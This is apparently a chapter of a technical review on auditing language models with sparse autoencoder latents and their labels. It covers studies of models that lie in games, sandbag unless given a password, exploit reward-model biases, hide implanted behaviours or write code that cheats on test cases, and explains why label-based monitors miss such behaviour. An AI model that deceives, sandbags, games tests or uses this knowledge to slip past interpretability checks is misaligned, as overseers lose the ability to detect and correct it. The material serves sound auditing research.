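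Relying on a single latent, with the temperature set to 0.01, also gave poor results on every collection, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to narrow and imprecise labels. The toolkit can average over many latents to limit the harm from a few bad ones, but an auditor who opens only the top match doesn't have that protection. The benchmark also can't show whether the audited model uses these latents when it acts, because the reader model only reads texts it didn't write.

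### What a search of the labels misses

Auditors can search the labels only for concepts they have already thought of. Jiang and colleagues found a habit that few auditors would think to search for. They examined 10,000 training examples for the language model Tulu 3, looking for latents in the prompts that tend to occur with particular latents in the replies. Latents for mathematics, lists and a typesetting format occurred with latents for "hope", because many of the training replies to mathematics prompts included the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu had learned to write this sentence too, even in reply to some programming questions.

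Sometimes a search for the right concept finds plenty of matching labels, but the latents play no visible part in the behaviour. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) placed 38 language models in a game where lying about their secret role was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. They then examined latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" in a public SAE for one of Google's Gemma models. Most stayed inactive during the lies, and the only one that fired reliably had a label about secrecy in interactions.

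The team also searched the Goodfire labels for Llama 3.3 70B and steered the model with more than 100 latents related to deception. None stopped the lying, even at the lowest setting, although suppressing a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate or that the model may represent deception across many latents. The latents could also respond to text about deception rather than to deception itself, as in the retrieval failures above, or the model could treat the lie as an ordinary move in a game. The experiments were small, and the team calls them preliminary, but they give good reason not to treat an inactive "deception" latent as evidence of honesty.

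A search by description will miss a latent with a poor label. On Neuronpedia, latent 45033 in the Goodfire dictionary is labeled "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", a fashion brand followed by words for dentures, electric bicycles and trees, so no sensible query would find it. Latent 978 has no label on Neuronpedia, though visitors can generate one.

Goodfire found a more systematic labelling problem in an earlier SAE for Llama 3 8B. Many of the most influential latents fire on special tokens and punctuation, and the labelling model tended to describe the token instead of the contextual information the latent carries there. The latents that auditors find by ranking on the assistant token are of this type, so one that tracks whether a grader is present might well be labelled "start of the assistant's turn".

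When several latents share a concept, the search may find only some of them. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary could represent New York City by combining latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", without a latent for the city itself. Neither label would mention New York City. Goodfire often found "echo" latents, which fire on similar inputs. Training doesn't discourage this duplication, because the penalty is the same for two latents at half strength as for one at full strength. Strengthening one echo was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour often required suppressing several. An auditor who suppresses only the top search result and sees no change may therefore have found the right concept but too few of its latents.

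To choose how many latents to include, Baker ranks them by how much larger their share of the total activation is in parts of images that show the concept than in parts that show other concepts. Baker then looks for the smallest number of top latents, up to 64, with which a simple classifier is at least 95% as accurate as one that uses the whole dictionary. An auditor could do the same with text, given enough passages with and without the behaviour. Baker argues that accuracy is only a rough guide, and that the real test is whether changing the chosen latents adds the concept to the output or removes it.

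Some latents are missing because the developer removed them. Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% from its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, but it doesn't say how many were dead and how many were harmful. The harmful ones mostly concerned graphic descriptions of crime, so their removal probably has little effect on an audit for a bias towards chocolate but may seriously limit one for help with violent crime.

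For the larger model, the removals account for at most about 2,300 of the 4,015 unlabeled latents. But an unlabeled latent may still be in the SAE. DeLeeuw and colleagues downloaded the 70B version without any labels and ranked its latents by activation. An auditor can do the same and write new labels for the latents near the top.

### Combining the search with a ranking

An auditor who has conversations in which the behaviour seems to occur can start by ranking latents by activation, without any idea of the cause. Searching the labels requires an idea of the cause but no conversations, so it is useful when the model conceals its objective well enough that no conversations look suspicious. It is also the quicker way to follow up a clue. If a ranking turns up one latent for exam marking, a search can find the others in minutes.

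Goodfire's tools, which it retired in February 2026, combined ranking with search by description, and ranked first. One function compared two sets of conversations and returned the latents that best distinguished them, and another sorted these by how well they matched a description. In the example in Goodfire's documentation, the conversations differ in whether the assistant talks like a pirate, and the description is "pirate". Ranking first makes vague queries usable. If "being evaluated" loosely matches 1% of all labels, a search of the whole dictionary returns about 600 latents. Among the 200 latents that differ most between suspicious and control conversations, chance would produce about two matches, so ten would be a lead.

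Sorting the shortlist by description brings back the problem of poor labels, so the auditor should not discard latents just because their labels match the description poorly. When Jiang and colleagues compared the replies of different chatbots, they first picked the 200 latents whose frequency differed most. They wrote new labels for these from the texts they were comparing before having a language model pick out the most interesting differences. One finding was that xAI's Grok 4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models, and a judge model confirmed this by reading the replies.

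DeLeeuw and colleagues also ranked latents by activation in a second experiment, where the model could trade on inside information. The ranking separated the replies that made the trade from the refusals. But the top latents had labels such as "financial trading transactions", as expected when only one group of replies trades, so the separation doesn't show that these latents are related to deception. Control conversations in which the model makes a legal trade would have made this a better test.

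Starting with the labels has a statistical advantage. Under the Bonferroni correction, an auditor who tests the whole Goodfire dictionary needs a p-value below about 0.0000008. After choosing 100 candidates by description, the auditor needs only

$$0.05 / 100 = 0.0005$$

so the test can detect much weaker differences, or the same differences in far fewer conversations. This holds only if the auditor fixes the list of candidates before looking at their activations.

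## How misleading and overly broad labels misdirect an audit

A faulty label can make an irrelevant latent look suspicious or a relevant one look uninteresting. The first error is usually less serious because the auditor can catch it by spending a few minutes reading the passages that activate the latent, although an auditor who skips this step may end up accusing a harmless model. Missing a relevant latent is more serious because the auditor never opens its page and so has no reason to question the label.

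### Five faults

Suppose an auditor is investigating the model that adds chocolate to recipes to get higher scores from reward models. Each latent in the table has a label with a different fault.

| Fault | What the latent does | Label | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Fires on text about reward models | Customer reviews | Hidden latent |
| Too broad | Fires on card tricks | Deceiving people | False lead |
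| Too narrow | Fires on scoring of any kind | Scores from reward models | False lead |
| True only of the reference corpus | Fires on chemistry in ordinary text but, after fine-tuning, also on biased replies | Chemistry terms | Hidden latent |
| Trigger without effect | Fires on recipes and promotes chocolate | Recipes | Hidden latent |

Poor labels can also hide relevant latents from an auditor. If a latent for reward models has the broad label "machine learning text", it is hard to pick out among other latents about machine learning. And a latent for scoring of any kind won't turn up in a search for "exam marks" if its label mentions only reward models.

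Outright false labels seem to be fairly rare. Besides "short substrings", Parkhamchuk and Payne found only one in their sample. It attributed a latent's activations to the preposition "on", but the latent responds to nouns related to television. An auditor looking for a bias towards a television channel would have no reason to open that latent.

Some tools can hide a mislabeled latent from the auditor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, remove latents marked as low-level or syntactic before passing the rest to the investigator agent. It also dropped every token at which the active latents did not form a coherent group. These filters remove a lot of clutter, but they will probably also remove a relevant latent if its label is about grammar.

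### Labels that cover too much or too little

Huang and colleagues measured both faults in labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. If $L$ is the set of test texts that fit a label and $F$ is the set on which the neuron fires, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|F|}$$

A label that is too broad lowers precision, and one that is too narrow lowers recall. The labels discussed earlier averaged 64% precision and one-half recall, so they would mislead an auditor in both ways. The neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia, and one labeled as responding to technology words, "specifically focusing on Linux and robots", fired in a sentence about a restraining order.

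Tian and colleagues noticed a similar problem with SAE latents, even though these should do better than neurons. When they had a language model imitate the passages that activate a latent, adding the latent's automatic label to the prompt made the imitations less likely to activate it. After inspecting samples, they blamed labels that were too general and imprecise.

Vague wording makes the problem harder to detect. More than 30% of the GPT-2 labels contain "related to". Huang and colleagues give the example "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Such a label is hard to refute because almost any activation on text about food seems to confirm it.

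Combining several units with similar labels does not help much. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the 16 neurons whose labels best matched a given description. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained on 16 random neurons.

Broad labels also tend to be shared by several latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examines 722 latents that researchers had labelled by hand. These latents had only 235 distinct labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. On average, a label narrowed the search only to the equivalent of about seven equally likely latents.

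These latents came from two models and many layers, so the figures may overstate the problem for an auditor with one dictionary. The 101 latents for plural nouns were spread over 18 places in the models, an average of fewer than six in each. But ten latents labelled "she" all came from the same place, and the sample is tiny compared with a full dictionary, in which far more latents are described with the same short phrases.

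### Latents that stay silent where their label applies

Sometimes a sensible label fails because of how the SAE divides up concepts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that respond to the first letter of a word. Latent 6510 in one SAE fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires on "short" and its variants instead.

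The model still has the information that "short" begins with S, and this comes from latent 1085. Its direction is only about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far this reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before setting it to zero. They call this absorption because the specific latent has taken over part of the general latent's function.

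The training penalty on active latents encourages absorption. In a simplified case, let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $h$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for the word is $s + h$. With a separate latent for each direction, both fire at 1, and the penalty is

$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$$

With a single latent whose direction is $s + h$, the penalty is

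$$\lambda \lVert s + h \rVert = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

Both versions rebuild the vector perfectly, so training favours the cheaper one, in which the "starts with S" latent stays silent.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in an artificial dataset with four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the general concept's latent stopped firing on examples that contained both. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably misses many cases, since it only counts those where the general latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent takes over.

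A latent labelled "deception" may fire on thousands of deceptive passages but not on the kind of deception found in the audited model. An auditor can't see this gap on the latent's page, which shows only text on which the latent fires. The latent that does fire on the model's deception may have a label about recipes or grading rather than deception.

Comparing the pages of similar latents can expose gaps between their labels and what they fire on. In *DECODE*, an interpretability researcher compared two latents in Gemma 2 9B. One fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state". The other fired only on "state". Both labels looked accurate until the researcher saw the two sets of passages together.

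In that study, the three researchers judged that at most 57 of 16,384 latents had been split in this arbitrary way. But by default, they examined only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.4. Latent 1085's direction has a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, so such a search could easily miss a case like it.

### Labels that no longer fit the model

Auditors often use labels written for a model before it was fine-tuned. *AuditBench*, for example, applies Goodfire's labels for Llama 3.3 70B to target models fine-tuned from it. If fine-tuning gives a latent a new role, its old label can hide that role. This could easily happen with latent 30277, which usually relates to chemistry and technology.

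Fine-tuning can also create false leads. Suppose it adds the same vector $c$ to the activation vectors of most tokens. If $e_i$ is latent $i$'s row of the encoder and $b_i$ its offset, the latent's value before the ReLU becomes

$$e_i \cdot (x + c) + b_i = (e_i \cdot x + b_i) + e_i \cdot c$$

If $e_i \cdot c$ is 1.0, a latent that was inactive on most text, with a pre-activation of −0.4, will activate at 0.6 on most text. If its label is "refusing a request", it will look suspicious, although its activation no longer has anything to do with refusal.

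A description of a model's internal state can depend heavily on the corpus behind it, even when the model has not changed. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied lenses, which translate a model's internal state into the words it seems about to produce. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, a lens fitted on English text and one fitted on Chinese text gave different top words for the same internal state on every prompt. Two lenses fitted on the same language differed on at most 10% of prompts. Lenses are not SAE labels, so this is only a parallel, but it is a reason to be cautious about any description when the text that produced it is unknown.

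### Labels that leave out the effect

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that activates mainly on text about business and finance. A label based on those passages would mention competition between companies, but amplifying the unit made the model write about war. The unit apparently promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". An auditor searching for violent language would not find the unit from those passages alone.

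The team therefore based labels on two kinds of evidence about the output. The first was the tokens that the latent's direction most promotes or suppresses, which can be found with one matrix multiplication. The second was the tokens whose scores changed most when the team amplified the latent on 32 short random prompts. A language model then wrote a label from the tokens, as it would from passages.

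Each label was tested by amplifying its latent while the model wrote, and doing the same for two random latents. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. On Gemma 2 SAEs that read the activation vector between layers, labels based on passages succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% for labels from the two output methods. In a second test, predicting which text activates a latent, labels based on passages did better than those based on output. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best on both tests.

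Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared passage-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 latents, using only labels that passed both tests. The two labels agreed in 41% of cases. In 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Auditors can add output labels with little compute, but these labels work only for effects that single tokens can express. For example, a habit of writing pointless decimal places would be hard to recognise from a list of promoted tokens.

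Labels may also fail to lead auditors to the units that matter. Huang and colleagues swapped neurons' activations between inputs on tasks that depended on common concepts, such as naming the capital of Canada, which depends on the concept of locations. On most tasks, choosing the neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random.

Choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. This evidence comes from neurons with early GPT-4 labels, not SAE latents, but it suggests that an auditor who finds latents by searching labels should measure how those latents activate on relevant text before spending time on them.

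### Suspicious labels in the sandbagging study

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* shows in detail what labels look like in an audit. The game involved five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two once they could train the models.

After the game, when everyone knew the answers, both teams examined Cedar and Oak with the Goodfire SAE. They could do this because the red team had fine-tuned both models from Llama 3.3 70B. The red team had built the three harmless models from other base models, so the researchers had no ready-made SAE for them and could not estimate the method's false alarm rate.

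The researchers ran the SAE on 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset and on transcripts of the game's evaluations. They ranked latents by average activation and by how often each was among the ten strongest in a sample, and the two methods gave similar results. The table shows some of the latents that ranked in the top ten by activation on the evaluations. A dash means the latent was not in that model's top ten.

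| Latent | Goodfire's label, shortened | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57634 | Explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request | 1 | – | 2 |
| 53054 | Careful, diplomatic tone | 2 | – | 9 |
| 54533 | Explaining a programming error and its solution | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4028 | Careful explanatory language with hedging | – | 4 | 4 |
| 49939 | Should reject the user's request | – | – | 5 |
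| 33404 | Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | – | 3 | – |

Labels about errors, hedging and refusal were also prominent for Cedar and Oak on the ordinary requests, while the original Llama's top labels were mostly about reasoning and completing answers. The researchers consider this weak evidence that a model knows it is making mistakes or holding back.

The reported totals weaken the evidence further. A latent that tracked deliberate underperformance should be more active on the evaluations, where Cedar underperformed, than on ordinary requests. Latent 54533, the one for programming errors, averaged 1.41 on both, with a total activation of 140.8 over Cedar's 100 ordinary requests and 738.0 over what appear to be 525 evaluation transcripts. Cedar's hedging latent was less active on the evaluations, averaging 0.45 compared with 0.79 on the ordinary requests.

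The labels also fit the text poorly. Latent 54533 was among Cedar's ten strongest on all 100 ordinary requests, few of which can have involved a programming error. Latent 33404 was among the ten strongest on 81 of them, although Alpaca is in English. A general shift caused by fine-tuning, as in the equation above, would explain this better than sandbagging. Flagging Cedar because of these labels would have been correct, but the same reasoning might have led an auditor to flag a harmless fine-tuned model.

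Latent 33404 was also one of the concealment latents in the rebuilt auditing-game model. Its label was no help in either case, and a filter like the one in *AuditBench* would probably have discarded it.

The researchers also searched for latents with labels about hedging, mistakes, failure and refusal. One was latent 17006, "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In Cedar, it was more active on the evaluations than on ordinary requests, and the gap was larger than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. That is the right comparison, which makes latent 17006 a better lead than latent 54533.

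Latent 17006 never ranked among the top latents, so auditors who read only those would have missed it. In Cedar, its activation on ordinary requests was 1.01 lower than usual, and the increase was visible only after the researchers adjusted for this. It was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed on each task. In Oak, it did not differ significantly with and without the password. The auditors in the game could not have made these comparisons because they had neither the original models nor the password.

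The unmodified Llama's top latent on the evaluations was 57634, whose label is about refusing unethical requests, although the model did not explicitly refuse anything. Auditors who saw this in a suspect model could have taken it as a sign of sandbagging. The evaluations included hacking challenges, so the latent may respond to requests that a model might refuse, whether or not the model actually refuses.

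The researchers say they remain largely divided on how useful SAEs would have been to the auditors. They suggest steering with the suspicious latents to see whether performance changes, but they did not try it. Testing harmless models fine-tuned from the same Llama model would be just as informative, because it would show how often suspicious labels appear in models with nothing to find.

### Checking labels before relying on them

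*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* treats automatic labels as hypotheses and tests them with new examples, altered prompts and interventions. An auditor can feasibly run the same tests on a shortlist of latents.

The simplest way to check a label is to reread the passages that activate the latent. In *DECODE*, three researchers did this for a sample of the latents in one SAE, each with labels from three language models, and trained a classifier to extend their judgements to the rest. They considered 45–51% of the latents well explained. They attributed most of the failures to latents that fire on text with no coherent pattern, for which no label would be right.

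The study then compared these results with a reference set of 233 latents that one author had judged more slowly, with help from a language model. A rule based only on automatic scores and similar measurements identified 10% of the incoherent latents and classified 58% of them as well explained. The three researchers identified 67–87% of the incoherent latents, but accepted only 55–75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the rule. Reading passages therefore removes many false leads but also causes some good labels to be rejected. Combining all three researchers' judgements gave much better results than using any one researcher's, so an auditor should not drop a latent on one person's judgement.

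It also helps to read the passages before the label. One of three researchers read a summary of the labels first. For a latent summarised as "missing", this researcher looked for that idea in the passages, found few matches and rejected the labels, then looked more closely and found phrases such as "citation omitted", which did fit. The researcher reversed two other decisions in the same way. The other two researchers formed their own view from the passages first and did not have this problem. Judging whether a latent's labels fitted took less than a minute on average, so an auditor can easily do it for a shortlist.

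The auditor should also relabel the shortlist on text run through the audited model, because rereading old passages won't reveal a role that a latent acquired in fine-tuning. There is no direct test of how much this improves an audit, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues show how much a reference corpus can miss. They took 1,850 Gemma 2 latents that appeared dead in Neuronpedia's data and wrote text based on each latent's effect on the output. Among latents that read the activation vector between layers, 62% fired on at least one of the new texts. A single token after the start-of-text marker was usually enough to make a latent fire.

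An auditor could also compare the old and new labels and start with the latents whose labels changed most, since fine-tuning may have given them new roles. Meng and colleagues propose writing labels directly from a latent's direction. Because that direction is the same before and after fine-tuning, such labels would help here only if the labelling model itself reflected the fine-tuning.

The best check on a broad label is near-miss text, like the passages about image recognition in the earlier scoring example. *Descriptive Collision* suggests finding such text by pairing the latent with another that fires on similar text. A judge model then sees passages on which only one of the two fires and picks which fit the label better. A label that suits both latents equally well scores about 50%. The paper does not test this method but estimates that it would cost 32 times as much as ordinary detection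 scoring. At the prices given earlier, that is only about $4 for 20 latents.

Near-miss prompts should also cover special cases of the concept, in case another latent has absorbed them. If the auditor has enough labelled examples, a useful comparison is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activation vectors. No SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested matched the probe's accuracy at identifying first letters. If the probe detects the concept in a passage where the latent doesn't activate, absorption is a likely reason.

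Control text helps rule out false leads, but the sandbagging study shows that one comparison is not enough. Comparing the evaluations with ordinary requests rules out latent 54533, which was equally active on both, but not latent 57634, which ranked first in the original Llama on the evaluations and outside its top 20 on ordinary requests. To expose that false lead, the auditor has to run the same evaluations on a model without the suspected problem.

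Steering a latent shows whether it has the effect its label implies, or one the label leaves out. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's experiments, steering strengths of about 2 to 3 worked best, and higher ones produced gibberish. Their labelling agent could steer but seldom did, because the results did not raise its scores. An auditor who uses such an agent should therefore explicitly ask it to steer.

The auditor should also steer with random latents for comparison. The sandbagging researchers found that adding random noise to a model's weights can raise its accuracy even on tasks where it isn't sandbagging. The best result across the noise levels they tried was, on average, 9% above the starting accuracy on tasks where the models sandbagged and 4% above it on tasks where they did not. Suppressing latent 17006 would therefore provide evidence of sandbagging only if it improved Cedar's results much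 more than suppressing random latents did.

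## What searching latents has added to audits

Searching latents has sometimes led auditors to hidden behaviours they would otherwise have missed, but controlled comparisons have not shown that it reliably makes audits more successful. Most of the evidence comes from investigator agents, which researchers can run hundreds of times with and without an SAE.

### The 2025 investigator agent

The investigator agent that Anthropic presented in July 2025 plays the same game as the human teams. It can talk to the target model, analyse the training data and use interpretability tools. To win, it has to discover that the model has learned about the supposed biases of reward models and exploits them. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools and found signs that the model recommends bottled water too often, then tested this and confirmed it.

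A single agent won the game 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, an easy mistake because every bias is a real finding but only a symptom of the objective. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

This is less of an improvement than it seems. If runs succeed independently, the probability that at least one of $n$ runs finds the objective is

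$$1 - 0.87^n$$

This is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. With many runs, the findings should include the right answer more than 42% of the time, unless the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Some of the remaining failures may therefore have occurred in the pooling, where the right answer has to be distinguished from the wrong ones.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which retrieves training documents by meaning, were key to winning. The two may have supplied much the same information. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the synthetic documents about reward models but failed with one trained without them. They worry that an SAE trained on such documents may be little more than a complicated way to search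 for the incriminating ones.

The success rates may not carry over to other audits, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for testing. The agents also sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that people would not, so a tool that helps them may not help a human team as much.

### How AuditBench presents latents to its agent

*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Two versions learned the behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it, and two from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. In each pair, one model learned to avoid confessing by imitating evasive replies, and the other through KTO, which also penalises confessions and was more effective.

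The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in each test it has at most one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it names ten behaviours that the target might have, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. The team ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

The SAE tool has no settings. When the agent calls it, the tool returns a list of latents that fired on 50 fixed prompts, with Goodfire's labels. To make the list, the team kept the 50 strongest latents at each token, filtered out syntactic ones, and dropped tokens whose latents scored below 0.4 on how well they fit a common theme.

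The agent could not have used the list without such filters. If each prompt has 40 tokens, keeping 50 latents per token leaves

$$50 \text{ prompts} \times 40 \text{ tokens} \times 50 \text{ latents} = 100{,}000 \text{ entries}$$

A person reading one label every three seconds would need 83 hours to read the whole list. At ten tokens per label, the list would take about a million tokens, 40 times as many as the agent writes in a whole investigation.

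The team chose the threshold of 0.4 by trying eleven values on 12 of the models. For each value, they gave a judge model the hidden behaviour and used it to assess whether the remaining latents were strong evidence of that behaviour. Lower thresholds left too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens. This is a sensible way to tune a filter, but it favours lists of latents that make sense to a reader who already knows the answer.

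The ranking seems a bigger weakness. It uses no control text, so latents that fire in every version of Llama may take up many of the 50 places. An average of 121 latents fire on each token, so the cut-off also removes more than half of them. Because the prompts are general questions for investigating any model, a latent that fires only on, say, requests to write a reward function may never make the list.

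### Little benefit on average and one clear success

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools don't look inside the model. One lets the agent write the first words of the target's reply, another has the target write the user's next message, and a third has the target continue text without chat formatting. When the agent had to think of the inputs itself, its success rate with these tools was 34.5% to 35.0%, about the same as with chat alone. When a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once, the rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

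Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs helped little on any type of model. The five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. But on the models trained with KTO, the agent did worse with these tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on models that learned from documents and 3.8 on models that learned from conversations.

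These figures come from the revised version of the paper. After the first round of experiments, the team scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and found that some target models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened because of a mistake in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst affected model, the share of flagged replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

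The SAE made the clearest difference on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. This model was trained on documents and received the weaker training against confession. The table shows how many of the 16 runs found the behaviour. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
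|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| First words of the reply, with helper | 15 |
| Plain text, with helper | 15 |

The list of latents included labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, even though the agent's prompts were not about regulation. These labels gave the agent a strong lead, and it then asked about AI policy until the model's bias became apparent. In the first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues saw labels such as "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks" on a related model.

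This is still only one case. If the SAE made no difference, the probability of a gap this large in its favour would be about 1 in 130 for a single model, so one such gap among 56 models would not be surprising. The transcripts make chance less likely, because they show the agent following up the labels. But the team tuned the SAE tool's filters on this model, among others, so the tool may work less well on models it was not tuned on.

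### Evidence shown and evidence used

Even when a tool turns up relevant evidence, the agent using it often fails to find the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To assess the evidence separately from the investigation, they collected each tool's output without an agent. A judge model that knew the hidden behaviour then decided whether each piece of output pointed towards it clearly enough for an auditor to follow up.

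The best example for SAEs is a model that cheats on programming problems it can't solve by writing code that returns the expected answers to the test cases. The list for this model included the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the hidden behaviour. But the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding problems, which the model could answer honestly. To expose the behaviour, the agent would have had to set an impossible problem, supply some test cases and read the code.

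The label was about the right subject but didn't describe what was wrong. Someone who knows the answer can see the connection immediately, but an agent has to think of the many things a model might do wrong with a programming problem and test them. The same difficulty arises with other evidence. The agent had summaries of test conversations that accurately described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but it mistook this behaviour for sycophancy.

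Noise also accounts for part of the gap. The summaries came from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for running test conversations, and agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents without summaries almost never raised. With the summaries, the overall success rate fell to 30.9%. A long list of latents may well distract an agent in the same way, because a few dozen suggestive labels can produce many false leads.

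Agents also underuse tools. In two thirds of the runs where a tool let the agent make the target continue plain text, the agent never used it. The SAE tool requires less initiative because a single call returns everything, but following up on the labels takes as much effort as before.

The helper model largely solved this problem for the other tools, and something similar might work for latents. For each group of related labels, it could write 20 varied tasks on that subject, including some designed to elicit misbehavior, and return the replies. For the programming labels, at least a few of these tasks would probably be impossible to solve. *AuditBench* tests each tool separately, so it provides no evidence on this combination.

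### The comparison with natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared SAEs with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, on the 2025 game. The new tool describes an activation vector with a short text instead of a list of latents. One copy of the model learns to write the description, and another learns to rebuild the vector from it. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction. Auditors read the description directly, so they don't need separate labels.

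The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the supposed biases, and the auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had no information about the original game. The team trained both the SAE and the new tool on general text without the synthetic documents, and placed both just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. As in 2025, the auditor could not win just by listing the model's habits.

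The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate with any combination of tools. It had latents for single biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The chocolate latent is of little use to an agent that has already asked for a recipe, because the chocolate appears in the reply.

Agents with the natural language autoencoder could win without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, ran the tool over the reply and found descriptions of the habit as a known bias of reward models. These descriptions appeared most often on the assistant token, which supports reading activations there, even though this SAE had no clear latent for the concept.

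The comparison is somewhat uneven because the team started training the natural language autoencoder from the target model's weights, which already contained what the target had learned from the documents. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions may come from this knowledge rather than from the activation vector, and the researchers acknowledge that the tool can in principle infer more than the vector contains. For an auditor this is only a partial objection, because anyone with the target's weights could do the same, and a description that reveals the objective is useful whatever its source.

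The layer also mattered. When the team placed a natural language autoencoder two thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The Goodfire SAE sits almost as far into Llama. The best layer may differ between the two models, but an auditor who finds only symptoms at one layer has a good reason to try an earlier one.

When the agent had only the pretraining text, which included the synthetic documents, searching that text worked at least as well as looking inside the model. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the synthetic documents almost at once, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. Agents that also had the data from later training did worse because they assumed the problem came from that data and searched it first. A developer should probably search its training data before its latents, but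 an outside auditor rarely has access to that data.

SAEs keep some practical advantages over natural language autoencoders. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation vector, so applying it to every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Its descriptions also contain made-up details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text, although the researchers generally found strong agreement when they checked the descriptions against SAE latents. An auditor could scan long transcripts with the SAE and use the natural language autoencoder only on tokens that look suspicious.

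### Behaviours that nobody implanted

Researchers planted behaviours in all of these targets. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models and tested whether SAEs, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders help explain it.

The CHIVE method samples 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. A language model picks out unexpected behaviours, and an agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 replies about a short function for generating random numbers, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had evidently caused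 it.

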